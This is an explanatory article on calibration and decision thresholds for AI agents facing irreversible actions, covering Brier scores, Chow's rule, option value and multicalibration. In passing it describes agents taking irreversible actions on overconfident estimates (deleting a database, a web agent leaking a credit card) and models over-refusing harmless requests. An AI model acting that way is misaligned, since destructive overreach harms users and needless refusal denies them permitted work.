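# Stakes-weighted calibration: judging agents by their confidence at decisions that cannot be undone

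## What is calibration, and what can an average hide?

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days to which she gives a 60% chance of rain, on about 10% of the days to which she gives 10%, and so on. The idea developed in weather forecasting, but it applies to any source of probabilities, including a doctor's prognosis, a bank's credit model, or an AI agent, which is a system built on a language model that takes actions such as running code, sending messages or paying invoices. If an agent attaches "90% sure" to many actions, it is calibrated when about 90% of them turn out to be right.

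The usual check counts every decision equally, which gives average calibration. But decisions differ in their stakes, meaning how much a wrong decision would lose, fixed before anyone knows the outcome. An agent can redo most of what it does in a day. A few of its actions are irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor its user can restore what the action changed, except perhaps with great effort or expense. For example, an agent might delete the only copy of a customer database. Stakes-weighted calibration gives more weight to decisions with higher stakes. The question is whether people should judge an agent's confidence by the average over everything it does, or mainly by the few decisions where a mistake would do serious, permanent harm.

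### From stated probabilities to a score

A single outcome can rarely show whether a stated probability was right. Rain on a day with a 30% forecast is unremarkable, for example, so testing calibration requires many forecasts. The standard way to display them is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plots how often the event happened in each group against the probability stated. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. When the stated probability is an agent's confidence that it is right, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

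An early table of this kind comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast gave less than a 20% chance, but only half the time when it gave 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

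Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a diagram into one number. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example. A forecaster says 40% half the time and 60% the other half, and it rains after 20% of the 40% forecasts and 80% of the 60% forecasts. Both gaps are 0.2, so ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing by trusting these forecasts, because correcting them to 20% and 80% would never change that decision. ECE therefore differs from decision loss, which is the payoff lost by acting on stated probabilities as if they were correct.

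ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the groups, so a reported value means little without the grouping rule. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve language models whether share prices would be higher ten trading days later. On the same 257 answers, ECE was 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten. A survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, gives a more extreme example with two equally common situations, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. A forecaster who states 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead states slightly above 50% for the first and slightly below 50% for the second, ECE rises to almost 0.5.

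The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, computed without sorting predictions into groups. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

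A little algebra shows why, and also shows what the score is made of. Let *p* be the stated probability (for an agent, the probability that acting is right) and *q* the frequency with which the event really happens when the forecaster states *p*. The expected squared difference is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on *p*, and it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Now let a share *w* of all forecasts fall in each group and write *ȳ* for the overall frequency of the event. Averaging over the groups and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in a few lines, gives the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

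Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty reflects only how variable the events are. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives each term a practical reading. Reliability is how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than always stating the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the score for always stating that frequency.

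### Calibrated and useless

The person who always states the overall frequency (the base rate) is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is right in the sense that calibration requires, and it is no help to anyone deciding whether today is a day for an umbrella. Its reliability term is zero and so is its resolution. Brier worked this comparison through for ten forecasts, of which three preceded rain. The real forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30%. (His formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the figures are twice what the modern version gives.)

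Real forecasts can also be similarly calibrated but differ in resolution. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, using a version of Murphy's split that doesn't require choosing groups by hand. The forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Korean Space Weather Agency were almost equally well calibrated, with miscalibration terms of 0.006 and 0.007. The American forecasts had a much better Brier score, 0.144 against 0.184, because their resolution was about twice as high. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin were markedly worse calibrated than the Korean ones, at 0.034, but distinguished flare days from quiet days better.

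Some audits check only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is a weaker test than calibration. Aggarwal's share-price answers would pass such an audit, since the mean stated probability of a rise was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of cases. But prices rose only 35.3% of the time where the models stated 55% to 65%, compared with 66.7% of the time where they stated 35% to 45%. The overestimates in the first group and the underestimates in the second cancelled in the mean.

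### A thousand decisions

The same cancellation can occur between routine and irreversible decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and states 99% confidence in each. It is right on 99.2% of the 990 routine decisions and 80% of the 10 irreversible ones. A routine error does 1 unit of harm and an irreversible error does 10,000, measured in whatever the user cares about.

| | Routine | Irreversible | All |
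|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stated probability of being right | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Frequency of being right | 99.2% | 80% | 99.0% |
| Expected errors | 7.92 | 2 | 9.92 |
| Cost of one error | 1 | 10,000 | – |
| Expected loss | 7.92 | 20,000 | 20,007.92 |

Average calibration looks nearly perfect. All the forecasts fall in one group with a pooled frequency of 99.008%, so ECE is less than 0.0001. Yet the ten irreversible decisions account for 99.96% of the expected loss. A user who trusted the stated 99% for every decision would expect a loss of about 1,010, when the true expected loss is about 20,008.

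The Brier score barely reflects the problem. It is 0.00982, all of it from the uncertainty term, because this agent always states the base rate. A better agent that stated 99.2% for the routine decisions and 80% for the irreversible ones would score 0.00946. Knowing which ten decisions are irreversible therefore improves the score by less than 0.0004.

Separating the decisions by stakes shows that the agent is underconfident by 0.2 percentage points on routine decisions and overconfident by 19 points on irreversible ones. It therefore lacks calibration within stakes levels, meaning calibration that holds separately for low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. If the analyst then averages the two gaps by number of decisions, the measured error shrinks to about 0.4 points. Weighting each decision by the harm a mistake would cause keeps the error visible, because the weighted frequency of being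 right is 80.2%, almost 19 points below the stated 99%.

The example treats an irreversible error as 10,000 times as bad as a routine one, but with about eight routine errors and two irreversible ones expected, irreversible errors account for most of the loss once the ratio exceeds about four. The argument does depend on the assumed drop in accuracy from 99.2% to 80%. If an agent is as well calibrated on its irreversible decisions as on the rest, weighting by stakes changes nothing.

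There is good evidence that pooled figures conceal errors of this size in real systems. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for documents, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct. Pooled over 954 of these estimates, ECE was 0.125. At the first step the agent understated its chances by 16.6 points, and at the sixth it overstated them by 32.0. Fitting a single correction to the pooled data cut the pooled ECE to 0.028, but among the steps with enough data to measure, the worst still had an ECE of 0.260. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems, but pooling can make opposite errors cancel in any model.

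Newer work finds the same pattern when cases are divided in other ways. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that Laya, a model that returns decisions of fixed types, had a pooled ECE of 0.073 over 1,065 items but was overconfident by 0.22 on choices among eleven or more options. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a program that predicts early in an agent's run whether the run will succeed. After a correction for base rates, the program's pooled gaps were 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure, but the gaps in the worst individual cells were 0.11 to 0.14. The error that remains after calibration has an older name, grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) finds it in image and language networks that were calibrated overall but overconfident on some groups of cases and underconfident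 on others.

None of these studies grouped decisions by stakes, so they show that an acceptable average can hide large local errors, but not whether those errors tend to fall on high-stakes decisions. Rare actions are a particular worry. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that frontier models can take actions to which they give very low probability, and that standard calibration metrics miss them. If an agent does something ruinous once in ten thousand runs, that run has almost no weight in an average that counts every run equally.

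"Stakes-weighted calibration" describes a goal, and researchers have no settled measure by that name. Weighted calibration error, an established term that Gopalan and Hu explain in their survey, sounds similar, but its weights depend on the stated probability. All 1,000 decisions in the example carry the same 99%, so any such weighting treats routine and irreversible decisions alike and finds almost no error. Multicalibration is closer to the goal because it requires calibration within each of many subgroups. Gopalan and Hu motivate it with a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population but wrong for a small set of patients with a certain medical history. If the subgroups were levels of stakes, multicalibration would require calibration at each level.

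### Honest numbers, thresholds and actions

People who want an agent to "be more careful when it matters" may want it to report its probabilities honestly, have a suitable threshold for acting, or stick to the threshold it has.

An honest probability reflects the evidence, whatever the stakes. The agent in the example should state 80% before its irreversible actions, however dangerous they are, because it is right 80% of the time.

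The stakes of a decision determine its action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting is better than not acting. A calibrated confidence of 80% may be more than enough for sorting an inbox but far too low for wiping a disk. Setting the threshold requires judging the possible gains and losses, and an agent can forecast perfectly and still misjudge them.

The agent must then follow the threshold and abstain when its probability falls short, whether by refusing, asking, waiting or handing over to a person. Aggarwal's experiment suggests that this step can fail by itself. The models could give the client a directional call, search for more information, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They made a call 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet their stated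 probabilities hardly moved, from an average of 4.7 points away from an even chance to 7.7. When the instructions told the models to classify the question first, they usually judged it unknowable and then almost never made a call. This evidence is imperfect because the stated probabilities were themselves worse than the base rate, and a market call in a test is not an irreversible action.

In the thousand-decision example, the fault is entirely in the agent's probabilities. Even if the agent always obeyed a strict threshold of 95% for irreversible actions, it would still go ahead all ten times, because it states 99% each time. Teaching it to lower its stated probability whenever an action looks dangerous would stop some of those errors, but the user could no longer tell whether an 80% reflected weak evidence or a dangerous action. A user who applied a strict threshold to the lowered number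 would also be counting the danger twice.

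## How sure should an agent be before it acts irreversibly?

The simplest case is an agent that must act now or never. As before, *p* is the probability that acting is right. Let *G* be the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it is not, both compared with not acting, which counts as zero. The expected value of acting is then pG − (1 − p)L, so acting beats abstaining when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(L + G).

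The action threshold is therefore L/(L + G), and it depends only on how large the loss is relative to the gain.

| L/G | Action threshold | Errors the agent can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 1 in 1,001 |

The last two thresholds are less than a percentage point apart, but the higher one allows only a tenth as many errors. The rule works only if *p* matches how often the agent is right. In the thousand-decision example, an irreversible error loses 10,000 units. If a correct irreversible action gained 200, the threshold would be 98.0%. The agent states 99% confidence, so it would act, expecting to gain 98 units each time. Because it is right only 80% of the time, it would instead lose an average of 1,840.

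Machine learning researchers know this as Chow's rule, after Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* dealt with pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for declining. The system should decline when its highest class probability is at most 1 − *c*. An agent that abstains gives up *G*, and its best and worst outcomes differ by *G* + *L*. Scaling that difference to 1 makes *c* equal to *G*/(*G* + *L*), so 1 − *c* is again *L*/(*L* + *G*). Meteorologists and physicians use thresholds of the same form.

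Some users can't weigh the harm of an error against the harm of abstaining, for instance because errors lose money and abstentions try people's patience. They can instead cap the average harm per action and let the agent act as often as the cap allows, or fix how often it must act and minimise the average harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to act when the expected loss is below some cutoff. The approaches differ only in how the cutoff is chosen.

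Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), advises against using the rule when a model has estimated the probabilities from data, and prefers to set the threshold from the model's observed errors. The survey adds that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally well calibrated everywhere. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on satellite and aerial images with a separate threshold for each class. An agent that is overconfident only about irreversible actions is also unevenly calibrated. Its developers could compensate by raising the threshold for those actions, but they would first need to know how overconfident the agent is about them, and they could then use that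 knowledge to correct the probabilities directly.

Many tests of agents imply a very different threshold. If a benchmark gives one point for a completed task and none for anything else, *L* and the threshold are both zero, so an agent does best by guessing whenever it has any chance of success. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an extreme case in which graders of web agents gave zero to both an agent that abstained and one that leaked a user's credit card.

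### Costly and irreversible

The formula L/(L + G) does not distinguish an irreversible loss from a merely large one. This distinction is unnecessary if the agent must act now or never, because being unable to repair the damage just makes *L* larger. Irreversibility matters in a second way when the agent could wait and learn something first.

By some definitions, every decision is irreversible. *What is a decision?* credits the decision scientist Ron Howard with describing a decision, in 1966, as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time only runs forward. He separates two narrower meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. The uniqueness of what an action destroys should be counted in *L*, while lost flexibility changes the decision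 rule.

Economists worked out how to account for irreversibility in the 1970s, starting with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and a paper by Claude Henry in the same year. In the basic model, which Fisher (1997) describes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a decision-maker can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and between the periods the decision-maker learns how much each use is worth. Let *D* and *P* be the later benefits of development and preservation, both uncertain at the start. Someone who preserves the land now can pick the better use later, which is worth E[max(D, P)] on average. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages values that choice at only max(E[D], E[P]). The first quantity is never smaller than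 the second, because choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing before. The difference is called quasi-option value. Analysts who overlook it make development look better than it is, and Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. An earlier paper, Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), has an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now yields an expected profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price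 rises expects a profit of $386 in today's money. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86, even after the loss of a year's sales.

Pindyck stresses that this result depends on both irreversibility and the chance to invest later. If the firm had to build today or never, it should build. It should also build today if the factory cost less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of finding out the price. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had stated the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting.

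### The threshold when the agent can check first

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it should delete a database, and that this confidence is well calibrated. Deleting the database gains 10 if it is the right decision and loses 50 if it is wrong. The expected value of deleting now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The now-or-never threshold is 50/60, or 83.3%, so an agent that cannot postpone the decision should delete.

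Now suppose the agent can ask the database's owner, who knows the answer, and asking takes time and attention worth 1. Nine times in ten, the owner says yes and the agent gains 10. Otherwise, it stops and loses nothing else. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, twice as much as acting now.

Write *c* for the cost of waiting to find out. Acting at once is at least as good as checking when

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ pG − c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/L.

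The new threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. *G* drops out of the formula because the agent collects the gain from a correct action whether or not it checks first, so checking only prevents the loss from a wrong action. Checking is better than giving up only when pG > c, which here means a probability above 10%.

| Probability that acting is right | Give up | Check first | Act now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
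| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −47 | Give up |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −20 | Check |
| 90% | 0 | 8 | 4 | Check |
| 99% | 0 | 8.9 | 9.4 | Act |

As the penalty for checking, *c*, grows, the range of confidence levels at which checking is the best choice shrinks from both ends. The range disappears when *c* reaches GL/(G + L), which is 8.33 in the example. From that point on, the now-or-never threshold of 83.3% applies again.

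If the agent could restore the database, the same logic would favour acting. Suppose someone always notices a mistaken deletion in time, and restoring the database leaves a total loss of 2. Acting now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, which is more than asking first is worth. By acting, the agent learns whether the deletion was a mistake while it can still be undone, which would be impossible if the deletion were irreversible.

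The option to check also makes overconfidence more harmful. An agent that states 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time does no harm in the now-or-never case, because both figures are above 83.3% and it should act anyway. When it can ask first, its stated 99% is above the 98% threshold for acting without asking, so it skips the question and has an expected payoff of 4 instead of 8.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes between two traditions in economics. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the choice has been preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving it. In the database example, learning the truth is worth 5 and holding off reduces the payoff by 1, so the quasi-option value is 5 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 4.

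Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, and an agent's decision whether to delete something is one. When the decision-maker can choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

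For an AI agent, the threshold depends on what happens after it asks the user a question. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, adapt Chow's rule to voice assistants, which may mishear a command or act on speech from a television. They assume that asking always leads to the right action in the end, because a user who says "no, fifteen, not fifty" has also told the assistant what to do. A wrong action then forfeits the gain G as well as causing the loss L, so the threshold becomes 1 − c/(G + L), where c is the penalty for asking. With G = 1 and c = 0.3, the threshold is 85% for a reversible action that would lose 1 and 97% for an irreversible one that would lose 10. For the database, the threshold rises only slightly, from 98% to 98.3%.

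Users sometimes answer questions vaguely or walk away, so Latif and colleagues' formula includes the probability that a question resolves the uncertainty. If it does so half the time, and missing a genuine request does no harm beyond the lost gain, the formula sets the confidence needed to act without asking at 60% for the reversible action and 93% for the irreversible one. Unreliable questions make acting without asking more attractive in both cases, but much less so for the irreversible action.

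Their article also shows how easily an agent can overestimate *p*. An assistant should execute a voice command only if the speaker was addressing it, had the authority to give the command, and said what the assistant heard. The probability that all three conditions hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, *p* is only about 86%. An assistant that relied on its 95% confidence in the words would therefore wrongly act under a 90% threshold. In the article's simulations, an assistant that accounted for each action's risk cut wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to at most 0.05%, or to at most 0.3% when its confidence was miscalibrated. These figures are optimistic because the simulations rely on the article's own assumptions, but on recorded audio, too, removing risk information made such errors about five times as common.

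### What a check is worth

Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" turned this kind of comparison into a general method. The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of deciding with it minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. For the database, knowing the truth is worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 5 in payoff to learn it. At *p* = 99%, knowing the truth would be worth only 0.5, so the agent shouldn't give up 1 to ask.

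A check is worth running only if it could change the decision. Suppose the agent cannot reach the owner but can quickly scan for recent use of the database, and a worrying result would lower its confidence from 90% to 85%. Since 85% is still above the 83.3% threshold, the agent would delete the database whatever the scan showed, so the scan would be useless. Asking permission from a user who approves every request without reading it is useless for the same reason.

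The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* adds that an imperfect check can't be worth more than perfect information about the same thing. In its example of an agent responding to a possible fire, checking for smoke carries a penalty of 20 units and has no direct benefit. The best policy still includes the check after a report, because the agent can act on the result. A sensor that detected tampering with the alarm would be worth at most 1.7 units. How alarming a possibility sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much effort to put into investigating it.

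An imperfect review can still be worthwhile. One that catches four in five mistaken deletions and never blocks a correct one raises the expected value by 4, before subtracting 1 for the review itself. Reviewing first then has an expected value of 7, compared with 8 for asking an owner who always knows whether the deletion is correct. Skipping the review is better only when the agent is more than 97.5% confident in the deletion.

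An agent needs to know which check to run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should pause when it can name what is missing. If a required detail is absent, the agent asks for it. If it cannot confirm the current state of a system, it runs one limited check and then either continues or hands over. If the action needs approval that nobody has given, it asks for approval. They also observe that an early irreversible step can restrict every later correction. On a long task, *L* should therefore include the damage to the agent's remaining steps as well as the immediate harm.

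### When not acting is irreversible

We have assumed so far that an agent that abstains loses only the gain it would have made by acting. That assumption is wrong when failing to act does permanent harm, as with a missed rescue or a lapsed deadline.

Let *M* be the harm that follows if the agent abstains when acting would have been right. Abstaining now has an expected value of −pM, and the now-or-never threshold falls to L/(L + G + M). With the same gain of 10 and loss of 50, but a harm of 200 from failing to act, the threshold is 50/260, or 19%. An agent that is 20% sure should act, and one that required 95% confidence before any irreversible action would be making a serious mistake.

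Waiting to check can be just as risky, because the opportunity may disappear in the meantime. In the original database example, asking first is worth 8 if the agent can still act afterwards. If the opportunity has a 44% chance of disappearing, asking is worth no more than acting at once. If losing the opportunity would also do harm of 50 whenever acting was right, the break-even probability drops to about 7%.

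Economists have also noted that waiting can be harmful. Pindyck mentions firms that cannot wait because a rival is about to enter the market or a patent is about to expire, and notes that irreversibility matters less as delay becomes more expensive. The OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis points out that a policy's costs and the benefits at stake may both be irreversible. A government that delays an emissions rule may allow permanent damage, but one that acts early may force companies to buy equipment they can never resell. An agent therefore can't decide whether to act or wait from irreversibility alone, and labeling the action "irreversible" but not the alternative will bias the agent towards doing nothing.

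Researchers already recognise excessive abstention as a fault in language models. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite two benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, that test whether models refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. They agree that such refusals are a failure, but argue that the field lacks an equally systematic measure of the opposite error.

### Losses without limit

As *L* grows, L/(L + G) approaches 1, and so does the threshold that accounts for checking. Latif and colleagues plot this for their voice assistant, whose threshold rises towards 1 as the potential loss from an action grows. Some probability below 1 is enough for any finite loss, but not for an infinite one. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so an agent that assigned infinite loss to the catastrophe could not take even routine actions such as sending an email.

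If an agent treats catastrophe as an infinite loss, checking its decisions doesn't help unless the check is perfect. Even if a review leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic mistake, the expected loss is still infinite. Abstaining doesn't help either, because inaction also has some tiny chance of ending in catastrophe. Expected value can't rank the two options, because both have infinite expected loss.

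One response is to deny that any loss is infinite. People who drive to work accept a small chance of death for a modest benefit, so in practice they treat death as a finite loss. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some level, which lets the agent act but makes its choices depend on an arbitrary cutoff. A third is to forbid a short list of actions and assign finite losses to everything else. This avoids paralysis as long as the agent can always comply by doing nothing, but its weakness is that doing nothing sometimes causes the harm.

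### Risk aversion and precaution

Expected value treats a loss of 50 as five times as bad as a loss of 10, but many users would disagree, especially if 50 is most of what they have. Take a user who owns 60 units and whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a standard way to model risk aversion. If the agent acts, this user ends up with 70 units if the action is right and 10 if it is wrong. The now-or-never threshold rises from 83.3% to 92.1%, so when the agent is 90% confident, the user would rather it did nothing. The same user would pay up to about 8.9 units to learn the truth first, compared with 5 for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

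Risk aversion and option value are separate reasons for caution. Fisher emphasises that the option value in these models does not depend on risk aversion, so even someone indifferent to risk should sometimes wait. Risk aversion also complicates the choice of how to measure a check's value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in the user's satisfaction from the most the user should pay for information, and advises against using the first to compare value across decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

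Precautionary principles depart further from expected value, some more than others. Under the mildest version, uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for ignoring it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports the criticism that weak versions are trivial, since nobody thinks people need certainty before they take precautions. Under a stronger version, which Sunstein describes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), people should pay a premium to keep the status quo, and their flexibility, while they gather information about an irreversible harm. This is option value in legal terms, and it supports the same choice as in the database example, provided the premium is no larger than the information is worth.

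Under the strictest version, an agent judges an action by its worst outcome, however unlikely. This would forbid deleting the database unless the agent were 100% sure that doing so was safe. Defenders can reply that calculating expected value requires a probability, and that for some harms nobody has a credible one. An analysis that leaves out those harms may badly understate the danger. In an article on the precautionary principle, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He objects to applying the principle everywhere because there are risks on all sides, so a universal rule of precaution forbids every option, "including no step at all". This objection is strongest when inaction is also dangerous, and much weaker when an agent can pause and ask without causing much harm or delay.

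*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* distinguishes precautionary principles about how to choose from those about what to believe. A principle about choice can raise the agent's threshold for acting or require a check. A principle about belief would have the agent treat a feared harm as more likely than the evidence suggests, which would worsen its calibration where the stakes are highest.

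## Is average calibration enough to decide well?

The threshold rules in the last section treat the agent's stated probability as the true one. An agent never knows the true probability of each event, but calibration is a substitute because it means the stated probabilities are right on average. Perfect calibration is enough to decide well when every decision has the same payoffs, but not when the stakes differ from one decision to the next.

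### Why trusting a calibrated forecast works

Gopalan and Hu state a theorem about a decision-maker who sees a forecast, chooses an action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and on whether the event happens. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, treating each one as the true probability earns at least as much, on average, as any other rule for turning forecasts into actions.

The proof groups decisions by stated probability. One group contains all the decisions for which an agent states 90%. A rule that uses only the forecast has to treat these decisions alike. Because the agent is calibrated, acting is right in 90% of them, so acting earns an average of 0.9*G* − 0.1*L*. The agent would calculate the same average from its stated 90%, so the option that looks better to it is better on average. The same argument works for every other stated probability, and a rule that is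 best within each group is best overall.

If an agent states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, it will wrongly act whenever the threshold for acting is between 80% and 90%. Only perfectly calibrated forecasts are therefore safe to take at face value whatever the decision-maker's payoffs.

This makes calibration attractive to anyone who publishes forecasts, because the forecaster doesn't need to know how people will use them. Someone who hates getting wet may take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10%, while the host of a garden party may move indoors only at 50%, and both can rely on the same forecast.

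People can also use calibrated forecasts to estimate how much they should expect to lose. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this accurate loss estimation. They consider it important because outcomes often arrive late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up all its patients. They also warn that the guarantee holds only on average over a population, not for any individual decision.

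The theorem is also limited because it compares only decision rules based solely on the forecast. It therefore holds even for a forecaster who is calibrated but useless because they always state the base rate.

### When the stakes vary

The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. Zhao and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption in their model, where the loss does not depend directly on the features of the case. An agent that both sorts email and deletes databases violates this assumption, because the harm from a mistake depends on the task.

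Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in every action. Half its actions are routine and half are irreversible. It is right 99% of the time on the routine ones and 91% of the time on the irreversible ones, so its average calibration is perfect. A correct action gains 1, a routine error loses 1, and an irreversible error loses 15.

| | Routine | Irreversible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of being right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
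| Frequency of being right | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Action threshold | 50% | 93.75% | – |
| Payoff the agent expects from acting | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Payoff it gets from acting | 0.98 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Payoff of the best choice | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |

The agent applies the right threshold to each kind of action but still takes irreversible actions when it should abstain from all of them. Although its ECE is exactly zero, following its own forecasts earns 0.27 per decision, a little over half of what it could earn.

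To see what has gone wrong, let *s* be the stakes level of a decision and *q(p, s)* the frequency with which the agent is right when it states *p* at that level. Acting then has an expected payoff of

q(p, s)G(s) − (1 − q(p, s))L(s).

Average calibration only requires *q(p, s)* to average out to *p* across the levels. The decision depends on its value at the level in question. Among the actions for which the agent states *p*, the average loss from errors is

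(1 − p) × (average L) + covariance of being wrong with L.

Average calibration ensures that the first term is accurate but does not limit the covariance, which is positive when errors are more common in high-stakes decisions. In the table, the first term is 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 and the covariance is 0.28, so the true loss from errors is 0.68.

An agent can be calibrated on average and still do badly on high-stakes decisions. If it states 99% confidence in every decision and is calibrated overall, 1% of its decisions are wrong. In the worst case, all of those errors are on high-stakes decisions.

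| Share of decisions that are high-stakes | Lowest possible frequency of being right on them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% |

An agent can have perfect average calibration and still get every high-stakes decision wrong if those decisions are as small a share of the total as in the earlier example of a thousand decisions. This is the worst case, and real agents are unlikely to reach it. But the rarer high-stakes decisions are, the less we can learn about them from the average.

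The theorem holds again if the agent is calibrated at each stakes level. The proof is the same, except that decisions are grouped by both stated probability and stakes. In each group the agent is right with frequency *p*, so taking the forecast at face value is the best rule among all those that use the forecast and the stakes. An agent that is calibrated at each level is also calibrated on average, because if it is right 95% of the time at every level when it states 95%, it is right 95% of the time across all levels combined. An agent that is not calibrated on average must therefore be miscalibrated at some level, but average calibration doesn't show that it is calibrated at any particular level.

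### Treating stakes levels as groups

Calibration within stakes levels is a case of multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination. A bank might assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's low average probability of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would exclude the members who were good risks. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration among the good risks too, if the data can identify them.

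Under multicalibration, the groups can overlap. A developer could ask for an agent to be calibrated on irreversible actions, on actions that spend money, and on actions taken late in a long task, even though a single payment may belong to all three groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that starts from existing forecasts and repeatedly corrects those that are off for some group. They prove that these corrections need not increase the overall squared error. In principle, a developer can therefore fix an agent's confidence at high stakes without making it worse on average, but the method needs each group to be large enough to learn from.

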